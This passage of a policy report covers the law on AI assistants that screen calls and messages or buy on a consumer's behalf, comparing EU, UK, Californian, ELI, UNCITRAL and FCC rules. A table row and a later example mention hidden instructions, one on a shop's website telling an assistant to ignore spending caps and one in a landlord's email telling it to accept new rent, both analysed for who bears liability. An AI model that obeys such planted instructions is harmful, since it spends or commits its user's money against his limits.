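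Barczentewicz, who wanted a looser law, also criticises the draft for asking the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to specify criteria for Article 22 decisions. Such guidelines might help people who use filtering assistants, because they could settle whether holding back an interview offer is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. That question might otherwise take years of litigation.

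The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists Article 22 among the main changes. This is consistent with the May compromise having survived, though summaries may omit some changes. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position. The original Article 22 and the Court's rulings on it therefore remain in force in December 2026.

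### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now make significant automated decisions on most of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds, including its own legitimate interests. The old limits still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

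The company must still tell people about a significant decision and let them respond to it, contest it and have a human intervene. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that the government can define further by regulation. In guidance written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said that a reviewer should weigh the software's recommendation, have the authority to go against it and consider other factors.

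The British approach is simpler for the sister's call. The company doesn't need her consent or a contract with her, because it can argue that it has a legitimate interest in filtering her brother's calls. She would still have a right to human intervention if the decision affected her significantly. But the rules are stricter for a hospital call about a transplant than for a landlord's notice, because the hospital call reveals something about the patient's health.

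California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. The rules apply when software replaces human judgement in a decision to provide or deny loans, housing, education, work or health care. The business must give notice, explain its use of the software on request and usually let people opt out. In some cases, it can instead let people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

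California defines human involvement more precisely than the EU. The reviewer has to know how to interpret the software's output, examine it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes would fail the second requirement.

Most personal assistants probably fall outside these rules. The regulations explicitly exclude spam and robocall filters, provided that they don't replace human decision-making. An assistant that turns down an interview might lose that exclusion, but the employer would still decide whether to offer the job. A Californian whose assistant held back a job offer would therefore have a weaker argument than the man in Europe.

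### The power to override in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to the idea of an override. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

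Under Article 14, the organisation using the system chooses who can override it. If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, a member of its staff must be able to override the assessment, but the applicant doesn't get that power. If Article 14 applied to a phone, it would do little to help a sister trying to wake her brother.

Few personal assistants will count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit, education, and classifying emergency calls or deciding which to send help to first. An ambulance service's system for ranking calls is therefore high-risk, while a phone assistant that decides whether a call from the ambulance crew wakes the patient's son generally isn't, even though a mistake by either could lead to a death. An assistant's email filter could become high-risk if a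 company sold it to employers for sorting job applications.

The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of organisations that deploy it, so a person who turns on call screening doesn't have to appoint anyone to supervise it.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties don't yet apply to anyone. Lawmakers adopted a separate part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. It postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, as Barczentewicz reports, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

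### Whether human review works

All these laws assume that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on this assumption and argues that the evidence contradicts it. People have trouble judging whether software is right, and they both defer to its mistakes and overrule its correct decisions. The paper also argues that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame front-line staff for the results.

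The Uber judgment and the Californian definition both demand more than a signature, so regulators can reply that this criticism applies to token review, which the law already rejects. Green considered this reply and found that policies calling for meaningful review rarely explain how to achieve it, and that common remedies, such as training staff or explaining the algorithm to them, don't reliably work. Reviewers with the authority to change a decision may therefore still be unable to spot a bad one.

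His evidence comes mostly from officials who see a steady stream of recommendations, such as judges given risk scores for defendants. A reviewer under Article 22 looks at one contested case, with the person's account of what went wrong. She should be less likely to approve the decision without checking it than a coder is to approve a fiftieth permission prompt. The man who missed his interview can tell her that he applied for the job last month, information the filter may not have had.

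On the other hand, even a perfect reviewer can't correct a wrongly held message that the recipient never noticed.

A company could test whether its reviewers recognise the filter's mistakes by mixing, say, 200 messages known to have been wrongly held into their ordinary work and counting how many they release. The share of complaints they uphold wouldn't show this, because it also depends on how many of the complaints are justified.

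Green would put more of the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and that tests support the planned form of oversight. The public would also have a say in whether to approve it. Public approval makes less sense for a phone feature that people can switch off, but requiring evidence still makes sense. A company could have volunteers make urgent calls at night from unfamiliar and withheld numbers, and publish how many woke the recipient.

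His warning about blame also applies here. A company that advertises a right to human review, or a menu for choosing who may ring, can answer a complaint by pointing out that the recipient never used it. If most people never open that menu, the company should have to defend the default it chose for them.

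## Consumer law, control over digital assistants and calls that may not be blocked

The GDPR might give the man who missed his interview a human review afterwards. Consumer law could help him earlier, by setting how much control he keeps over an assistant while it works for him. European lawyers have drafted rules on this for assistants that buy things, but the drafts concern contracts, so they apply to held messages only by analogy. The United States already has binding rules for phone companies that block calls, but these mostly cover filters in the phone network, not those on the phone itself.

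### Rules for an assistant that shops

The European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit that proposes improvements to European law, adopted model rules in April 2025 on digital assistants, meaning AI-driven software that helps consumers make or carry out contracts. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) offers the 25 articles as inspiration for legislators, so no company has to follow them. According to the law firm Freshfields, existing EU law doesn't specifically deal with automated contracting, apart from a narrow provision in the Data Act.

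The rules cover both the contract under which a supplier provides the consumer with the assistant and the contract the consumer makes when using the assistant to buy from a trader. The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), an account of a launch event, explains the main articles. Article 6 preserves the consumer's control by requiring the supplier to build in a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. Articles 12 and 15 deal with conflicts of interest and require a supplier to warn users if it learns that a trader is a problem. Article 22 limits when an assistant's unexpected act binds the consumer.

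### One purchase under both models

Suppose a man asks his assistant to replace his coffee machine for no more than €150. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* gives such spending caps as an example of the rules shopping agents work under. At noon the assistant finds a suitable machine for €129, but the price rises to €149 at six and the man is on a plane until nine.

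Under the confirmation model, the assistant asks whether to order the machine and waits. He doesn't answer, so the offer lapses. He pays €20 more if he still wants the machine when he lands, but he has lost nothing by waiting if his sister gave him one that morning.

Under the objection model, the assistant tells him it will order the coffee machine at six unless he objects. By the time he lands, it has placed the order. If he wants the machine, he has saved €20. If he doesn't, EU law generally gives him 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase, though he usually has to pay the return postage, which might be €8.

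If q is the probability that he no longer wants the machine, the objection model is better on average when 8q is less than 20(1 − q), which means q is below about 71%. For a concert ticket with the same price and discount, he usually has no right to withdraw. An unwanted ticket therefore costs him the full €129, and the objection model is better on average only if q is below about 13%.

The better model therefore depends mainly on whether the buyer can undo the purchase. Article 6, as the ELI describes it, doesn't make the choice of model depend on this, so a supplier could use the objection model for tickets too. Confirmation is also an imperfect safeguard, since people may approve requests as carelessly as the coding testers did after 50 prompts.

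A filtering assistant on the man's phone might also save the shopping assistant's notice for an evening summary, and he would then miss the deadline to object even if he had been at home all afternoon. A designer could start the six-hour period only once he has opened the notice, but then some good offers would lapse. A simpler solution would be to let notices of pending purchases through the filter, provided that shops can't disguise adverts as such notices.

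### Settings the supplier chose

The European Law Institute's interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), which examined existing law before the project drafted the model rules, proposes that suppliers disclose any settings they have chosen in advance, such as a limit on which traders the assistant may order from. Consumers should also be able to set and revise various parameters. The report links this to its premise that everything the assistant does counts legally as the consumer's own act, so consumers who have to live with the results need ultimate control.

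Under this principle, a filtering assistant would tell the recipient at the start that it holds calls from unknown numbers at night and show him how to change that. This disclosure would have helped the kidney patient if his phone came with screening switched on, but it would have helped less if the explanation was one of twelve screens he tapped through on the day he bought the phone.

Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with by disclosure alone. The interim report considers requiring an assistant to serve only the consumer, but finds full and clear disclosure of a possible conflict more viable. Disclosure helps a shopper whose assistant favours certain shops, because he can compare prices elsewhere. But if a phone company charged businesses for a badge that made its filter more likely to let their calls through, a recipient who knew about the badge still couldn't see which calls would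 have reached him without it. A ban on selling priority in call filters would protect him better.

Two more of the report's principles carry over quite well. One extends the existing protection against manipulating consumers to attempts to manipulate their assistants, which would include a sales email written to make the software classify it as urgent. The other requires both sides to disclose that they are using a digital assistant. A caller who mistakes the software for the recipient's secretary may assume that he already knows what she said, but if she knows it is software, she can explain herself more fully or try another number.

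### Orders nobody expected

An assistant might order fifteen coffee machines for €1,935 instead of just one. In 2023, the interim report left such mistakes to national contract law and to the consumer's claim against the supplier. The 2025 rules go further, because under Article 22 the consumer may not be bound by the assistant's act if it departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) takes a different approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024 and also a template for national legislation. Under Article 7, an act by an automated system is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't disown the act merely because its outcome was unexpected.

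Article 8 softens this, but countries can adopt the Model Law without it. The article prevents the other party from relying on an act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) explains that an act is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had he known about the act from the start. Programming errors and interference by third parties can both cause such acts.

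The guide mainly concerns commercial parties, but a consumer purchase shows how the tests differ. The last column is less certain, because courts would have to decide what users can reasonably expect from an assistant.

| What the assistant orders | Could the shop rely on the order under UNCITRAL's Article 8? | Would the buyer be bound under ELI's Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| A €140 machine in a colour he dislikes | Yes | Yes |
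| A €900 machine, because of a software fault | Probably, since other customers buy such machines on purpose | Probably not |
| Fifteen machines for a small flat | Perhaps not, since the shop should have suspected a mistake | Probably not |
| A €900 machine, because the shop hid instructions to ignore spending caps on its website | No | Probably not |

The two texts differ most over the €900 machine ordered because of a fault. Under UNCITRAL's approach, the buyer bears the loss unless another rule of law releases him, whereas under ELI's an innocent shop may lose the sale. The Model Law does not affect any claim the buyer has against the company that provided the assistant, so that company may end up paying in either case.

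Businesses can also settle these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the ELI has not yet approved, offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome. Suppose a café's contract with a wholesaler allows orders of up to 50 kg of coffee a week, but the owner sets her assistant's limit at 20 kg and it orders 40 kg. The order is expected under the definition based on the contract's limit, but unexpected under the one based on her own setting. Under the third, based on what the parties could reasonably expect, the answer may depend on circumstances such as whether it is Christmas week.

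Under one of the draft's options, the order stands unless the owner promptly notifies the wholesaler that she doesn't want to be bound. Like the objection model, this treats her silence as acceptance. It is fair only if she checks her assistant's orders often enough to notice the mistake.

### Objections to the model rules

Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the ELI had avoided treating assistants as legal agents. The model rules call assistants tools, but Article 22 lets a consumer disown a purchase made by his assistant, much as an employer can sometimes disown a contract that an employee made without authority. People have no such right over what they produce with ordinary tools, such as a letter written on a typewriter. The classification matters because judges may look to the law of agency for answers that the rules don't give.

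Tang also worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably, and suggested that some of the liability rules might burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads the digital transition unit in the European Commission's justice department, shared the concern about innovation. He valued the legal certainty the rules would bring but thought some might impose overly rigid duties.

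The reporters, as the ELI calls the professors who drafted the rules, have given only a partial answer. At the event, Marie Jull Sørensen emphasised transparency, accountability and strong consumer safeguards. The discussion also covered the argument that suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk. Smaller companies have lighter duties, which partly addresses the concern about cost. Another reporter, Busch, argues in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that acting too late is now the greater danger, because the EU regulated online platforms only after a few dominated and intervention had become difficult and costly.

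Busch's argument supports making rules now, but it doesn't show that these rules are proportionate. The argument about avoiding risk is stronger, since a supplier can test its assistant on thousands of orders before a customer loses money. It applies even more to filtering, because the supplier may see patterns across millions of held messages, while recipients may not even see their own. Neither argument justifies making an innocent shop bear the loss from a fault in someone else's software. The rules would be fairer to traders if the supplier had to compensate them for that loss.

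### Applying contract rules to messages

A filtering assistant that replies to a message may make or change a contract. If a tenant's assistant answers his landlord's email with "Thank you, he accepts the new rent", UNCITRAL's rules on contracts would apply directly in a country that had adopted them. The tenant would be in a weak position under Article 8, because the reply looks normal and the landlord has little reason to doubt it. The tenant would have a much better case if the landlord had hidden an instruction to accept in the email.

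Holding an email doesn't form a contract, so either text applies only by analogy. UNCITRAL's starting point suggests that someone who chooses a filter should bear the risk that it holds his mail, as he would if he hired a forgetful secretary. But the second condition in Article 8 suggests an exception. If the assistant tells the landlord that it is holding his notice until 1 June, the landlord knows that the tenant hasn't read it and would have a weaker claim to enforce a 30 May deadline.

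A notice to the sender is also useful outside disputes, because a landlord who receives one can write a letter and a sister can call again. However, tenants with a long holding period could use it to put off unwelcome news indefinitely, so a law on held messages would need to limit how long the notice could excuse the recipient.

### The right to speak to a person

Directive (EU) 2023/2673, a consumer law that member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026, already lets people who buy financial services at a distance ask for human intervention if the company uses online tools, such as a chatbot. They can ask before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person who responds must use the same language as the company's mandatory pre-contract information.

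Suppose a man is opening a savings account and the bank's chatbot can't tell him clearly whether he may withdraw money early. He can ask for a person to explain. He doesn't have to show that software has made a decision with serious effects, as he would under Article 22 of the GDPR. But this right only covers explanations, so if the bank's software refuses to open the account, he has to rely on the GDPR to challenge the decision. Laws on particular financial products can have their own rules on explanations, which apply instead.

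LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) notes that consumers have no right to human contact that applies across all sectors. Even such a right would do little for a sister trying to reach her brother through his assistant. A bank could satisfy it by putting any employee on the line, but she needs to speak to her brother. A law could also require the assistant's provider to staff a helpline for callers, but its employees would need the power to make his phone ring.

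The directive also restricts manipulative website design in financial services. Member states must address at least one of three practices: giving some choices more prominence, asking repeatedly about a choice the consumer has already made, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. The same practices could distort people's choices in an override menu. If a phone asks its owners every week whether they want to turn screening on, and never asks again once they agree, some will eventually agree just to stop being asked.

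### Misleading defaults and the Digital Fairness Act

The Commission plans to deal with manipulative design more generally in a Digital Fairness Act. LexisNexis reported in June 2025 that a draft was due in the third quarter of 2026, but by February 2026 the expected date had moved to the fourth quarter. The act would impose no duties until the European Parliament and the member states had agreed to it. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, recommends that the act concentrate on filling gaps and simplifying existing law.

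Existing law covers some defaults. If a shop uses a pre-ticked box to add paid insurance to an order, the customer can get that money back. EU law also prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. A phone maker that advertised that its filter never misses an important call could break this rule if the claim led people to buy the phone.

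A default that sends unknown callers to voicemail is harder to challenge. The recipient isn't paying extra and may have bought the phone for other reasons. A useful rule in the new act would therefore address how the default affects him after the purchase. It could require the company to show that most users would want the setting if they understood it. A company could test this by explaining the filter to a random sample of customers and counting how many left it on.

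### Calls that American phone companies may not block

In 2019 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that phone companies may block calls by default if they use reasonable methods to identify unwanted calls, tell customers about the blocking and let them opt out (an objection model). The FCC then added safeguards, mostly in 2020.

A phone company must never block a call to 911, the American emergency number. It must also make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency call centres and government emergency numbers. This second duty is weaker because a company can recognise a call to 911 from the digits the caller dials, but has to rely on the calling number to recognise a call from an emergency centre, and a criminal can fake that number.

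A transplant hospital gets no special protection here, because its number isn't usually a government emergency number, but it can dispute a block. A company that blocks calls must publish a single contact point where callers can do this free of charge. The company must resolve disputes within a reasonable time and give at least a status update within 24 hours. If a caller makes a credible claim and the company finds that it was wrong to block the calls, it must promptly stop blocking them.

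An update the next day would come too late to save the kidney offer. But the complaint could still help other patients, because a company that unblocks the hospital's number does so for all its customers. The sender also controls the complaint, whereas under the GDPR it is unclear whether a sender has any claim. Hospitals make thousands of calls, so they are more likely than any one patient to notice a problem.

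Customers can ask for a list of the calls that the company's analysis software blocked in the previous 28 days, with the phone number, date and time of each. The company must provide it free within three business days. The list partly solves the problem of unnoticed errors, but only for customers who suspect a mistake and ask. A monthly text with a count of blocked calls and a link to the list would reach more people.

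### Telling the caller

When analysis software blocks a call, the phone company must also immediately send a code back to where the call began. In February 2025, the FCC chose 603+ as the standard code for internet-based phone networks and gave companies until March 2026 to adopt it. The code shows that a network blocked the call and includes contact details for disputing the decision.

A hospital's switchboard needs such a code to distinguish a blocked call from one that the patient declined. The hospital can then set its system to try his landline at once and send the phone company a complaint when a call is blocked. A passer-by who calls from her own phone benefits much less, because her handset may play only a tone or a short recording. Older phone networks may also drop some of the information.

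Spammers receive the code too. A robocaller who learns that a number no longer works can switch to another within minutes, so the notice makes the filter somewhat easier to evade. In its rule, the FCC accepts this drawback for the sake of lawful callers, which seems sensible, since a bulk caller would soon detect the blocking from its falling answer rate anyway.

For a personal assistant, the choice is less clear. A message saying "This call did not ring" would prompt a frightened sister to call again, but it would also tell an abusive husband that his wife had removed his override. A neutral message to every caller, such as "If this is urgent, call again within three minutes", would help the sister just as much without revealing the user's settings.

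### A list of critical numbers

In 2019 the FCC proposed a Critical Calls List of numbers that phone companies could never block. It would have included emergency call centres and other government emergency numbers, and the FCC asked whether to add others. Hospitals, schools, banks and alarm companies could all make a reasonable case for being included.

The obvious risk was that criminals would fake the numbers on the list. The list would be hard to keep secret, because every phone company would need a copy and many of the organisations publish their numbers so that people can recognise them. Each new entry would also give criminals another number to fake, and people are more likely to trust a call that seems to come from their bank than one from a stranger.

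To reduce this risk, the proposal protected only authenticated calls. Under the American system, the caller's phone company vouches for the caller's number with a digital signature, which the recipient's company checks. Suppose 2,000 genuine calls and 3,000 fake ones display listed numbers in a day. If 90% of the genuine calls and 1% of the fakes pass the check, the list guarantees delivery of 1,800 genuine calls and 30 fakes. The other 200 genuine calls go through the ordinary filter, which may still deliver them.

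The signature works only over internet-based networks, so a small hospital with old equipment is more likely to be among those 200. A failed check should therefore remove the guarantee but not automatically block the call.

In 2020 the FCC decided against the list and kept the duty to make reasonable efforts. Companies remain free to build their own lists, and criminals don't get a single national target, but a hospital may have to persuade several companies separately.

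A list in the network would have one large advantage for the kidney patient, because the phone company can usually see a coordinator's number even when she withholds it from him. The company could check the number against a list of transplant centres and signal to his phone that a verified hospital is calling, without revealing the number. Phone makers would then have to design their filters to recognise that signal.

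### Phone companies and handsets

The duties the FCC imposes apply to phone companies, including when they hire another firm to decide which calls to block. They probably don't reach an assistant on the handset that answers a call after the phone company has delivered it. The same hospital call could fall under different rules depending on whether the phone company's software or the assistant stopped it.

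| | Call blocking by a US phone company | Screening by an assistant on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services calling back | All reasonable efforts not to block | Up to the maker; Apple pauses screening for 24 hours after an emergency call |
| Caller disputes the decision | Free contact point, with an update within 24 hours | No equivalent duty |
| Notice to the caller | Immediate code through the network | Up to the maker; often a spoken question or voicemail |
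| Record for the recipient | List of the past 28 days, on request | Up to the maker; often a call list or transcript |

There is some reason to treat call screening differently from blocking in the network. A recipient chooses to turn on screening on his own phone and can usually turn it off in a minute. A network block happens before his phone has any record of the call. Screening can also be gentler, since the caller gets to explain herself.

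Those reasons weaken when a phone maker turns its assistant on by default. A company with 100 million users then decides what happens to more calls than many phone companies do. A legislator could extend the requirements for a contact point and a list of held calls to such companies without much extra work, because the software already records which calls it stopped. The duty to send a code back would make less sense, since an assistant that has answered a call can tell the caller what will happen to her message.

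None of these duties requires a company to publish how many lawful calls it wrongly blocks. The American rules give designers tested procedures to copy, but they therefore don't show how well those procedures work.

### Alerts that users cannot switch off

Public emergency alerts are the only override that many people can't refuse. In the United States, phone owners can switch off government alerts about missing children, severe weather and other dangers, but not National Alerts, which come from the president or the head of the federal emergency agency. Germany also doesn't let people turn off its highest level of warning. Britain lets people turn off all emergency alerts.

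Phone masts broadcast these alerts to every compatible phone in an area, without going through the recipient's list of contacts. The sender needs no phone numbers and learns nothing about who received the message. The phone makes a distinctive sound and displays a short text. The authority's compulsory right is very narrow, because it can't read messages, see who is asleep or change a setting.

The argument for a channel that users may not block is strongest when a danger is rare, affects many people at once and leaves them no time to learn of it another way. An offer of a donor kidney is just as urgent for the patient, but it concerns one person, who can choose to let the hospital's calls through. Giving every hospital a compulsory channel would let thousands of people wake anyone, and attackers would have a reason to steal any of their accounts.

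Even a narrow right to override a user's settings can put people in danger. Before a nationwide test of emergency alerts in the United States in October 2023, organisations that help victims of domestic violence advised people with a hidden phone to turn it off completely, because the alert could reveal the phone to an abuser. Switching off alerts in the phone's settings would not have blocked the test alert.

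Authorities also send false warnings. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. Some people said goodbye to their families in that time. Americans can switch off this category of warning, and some of those people may since have done so.
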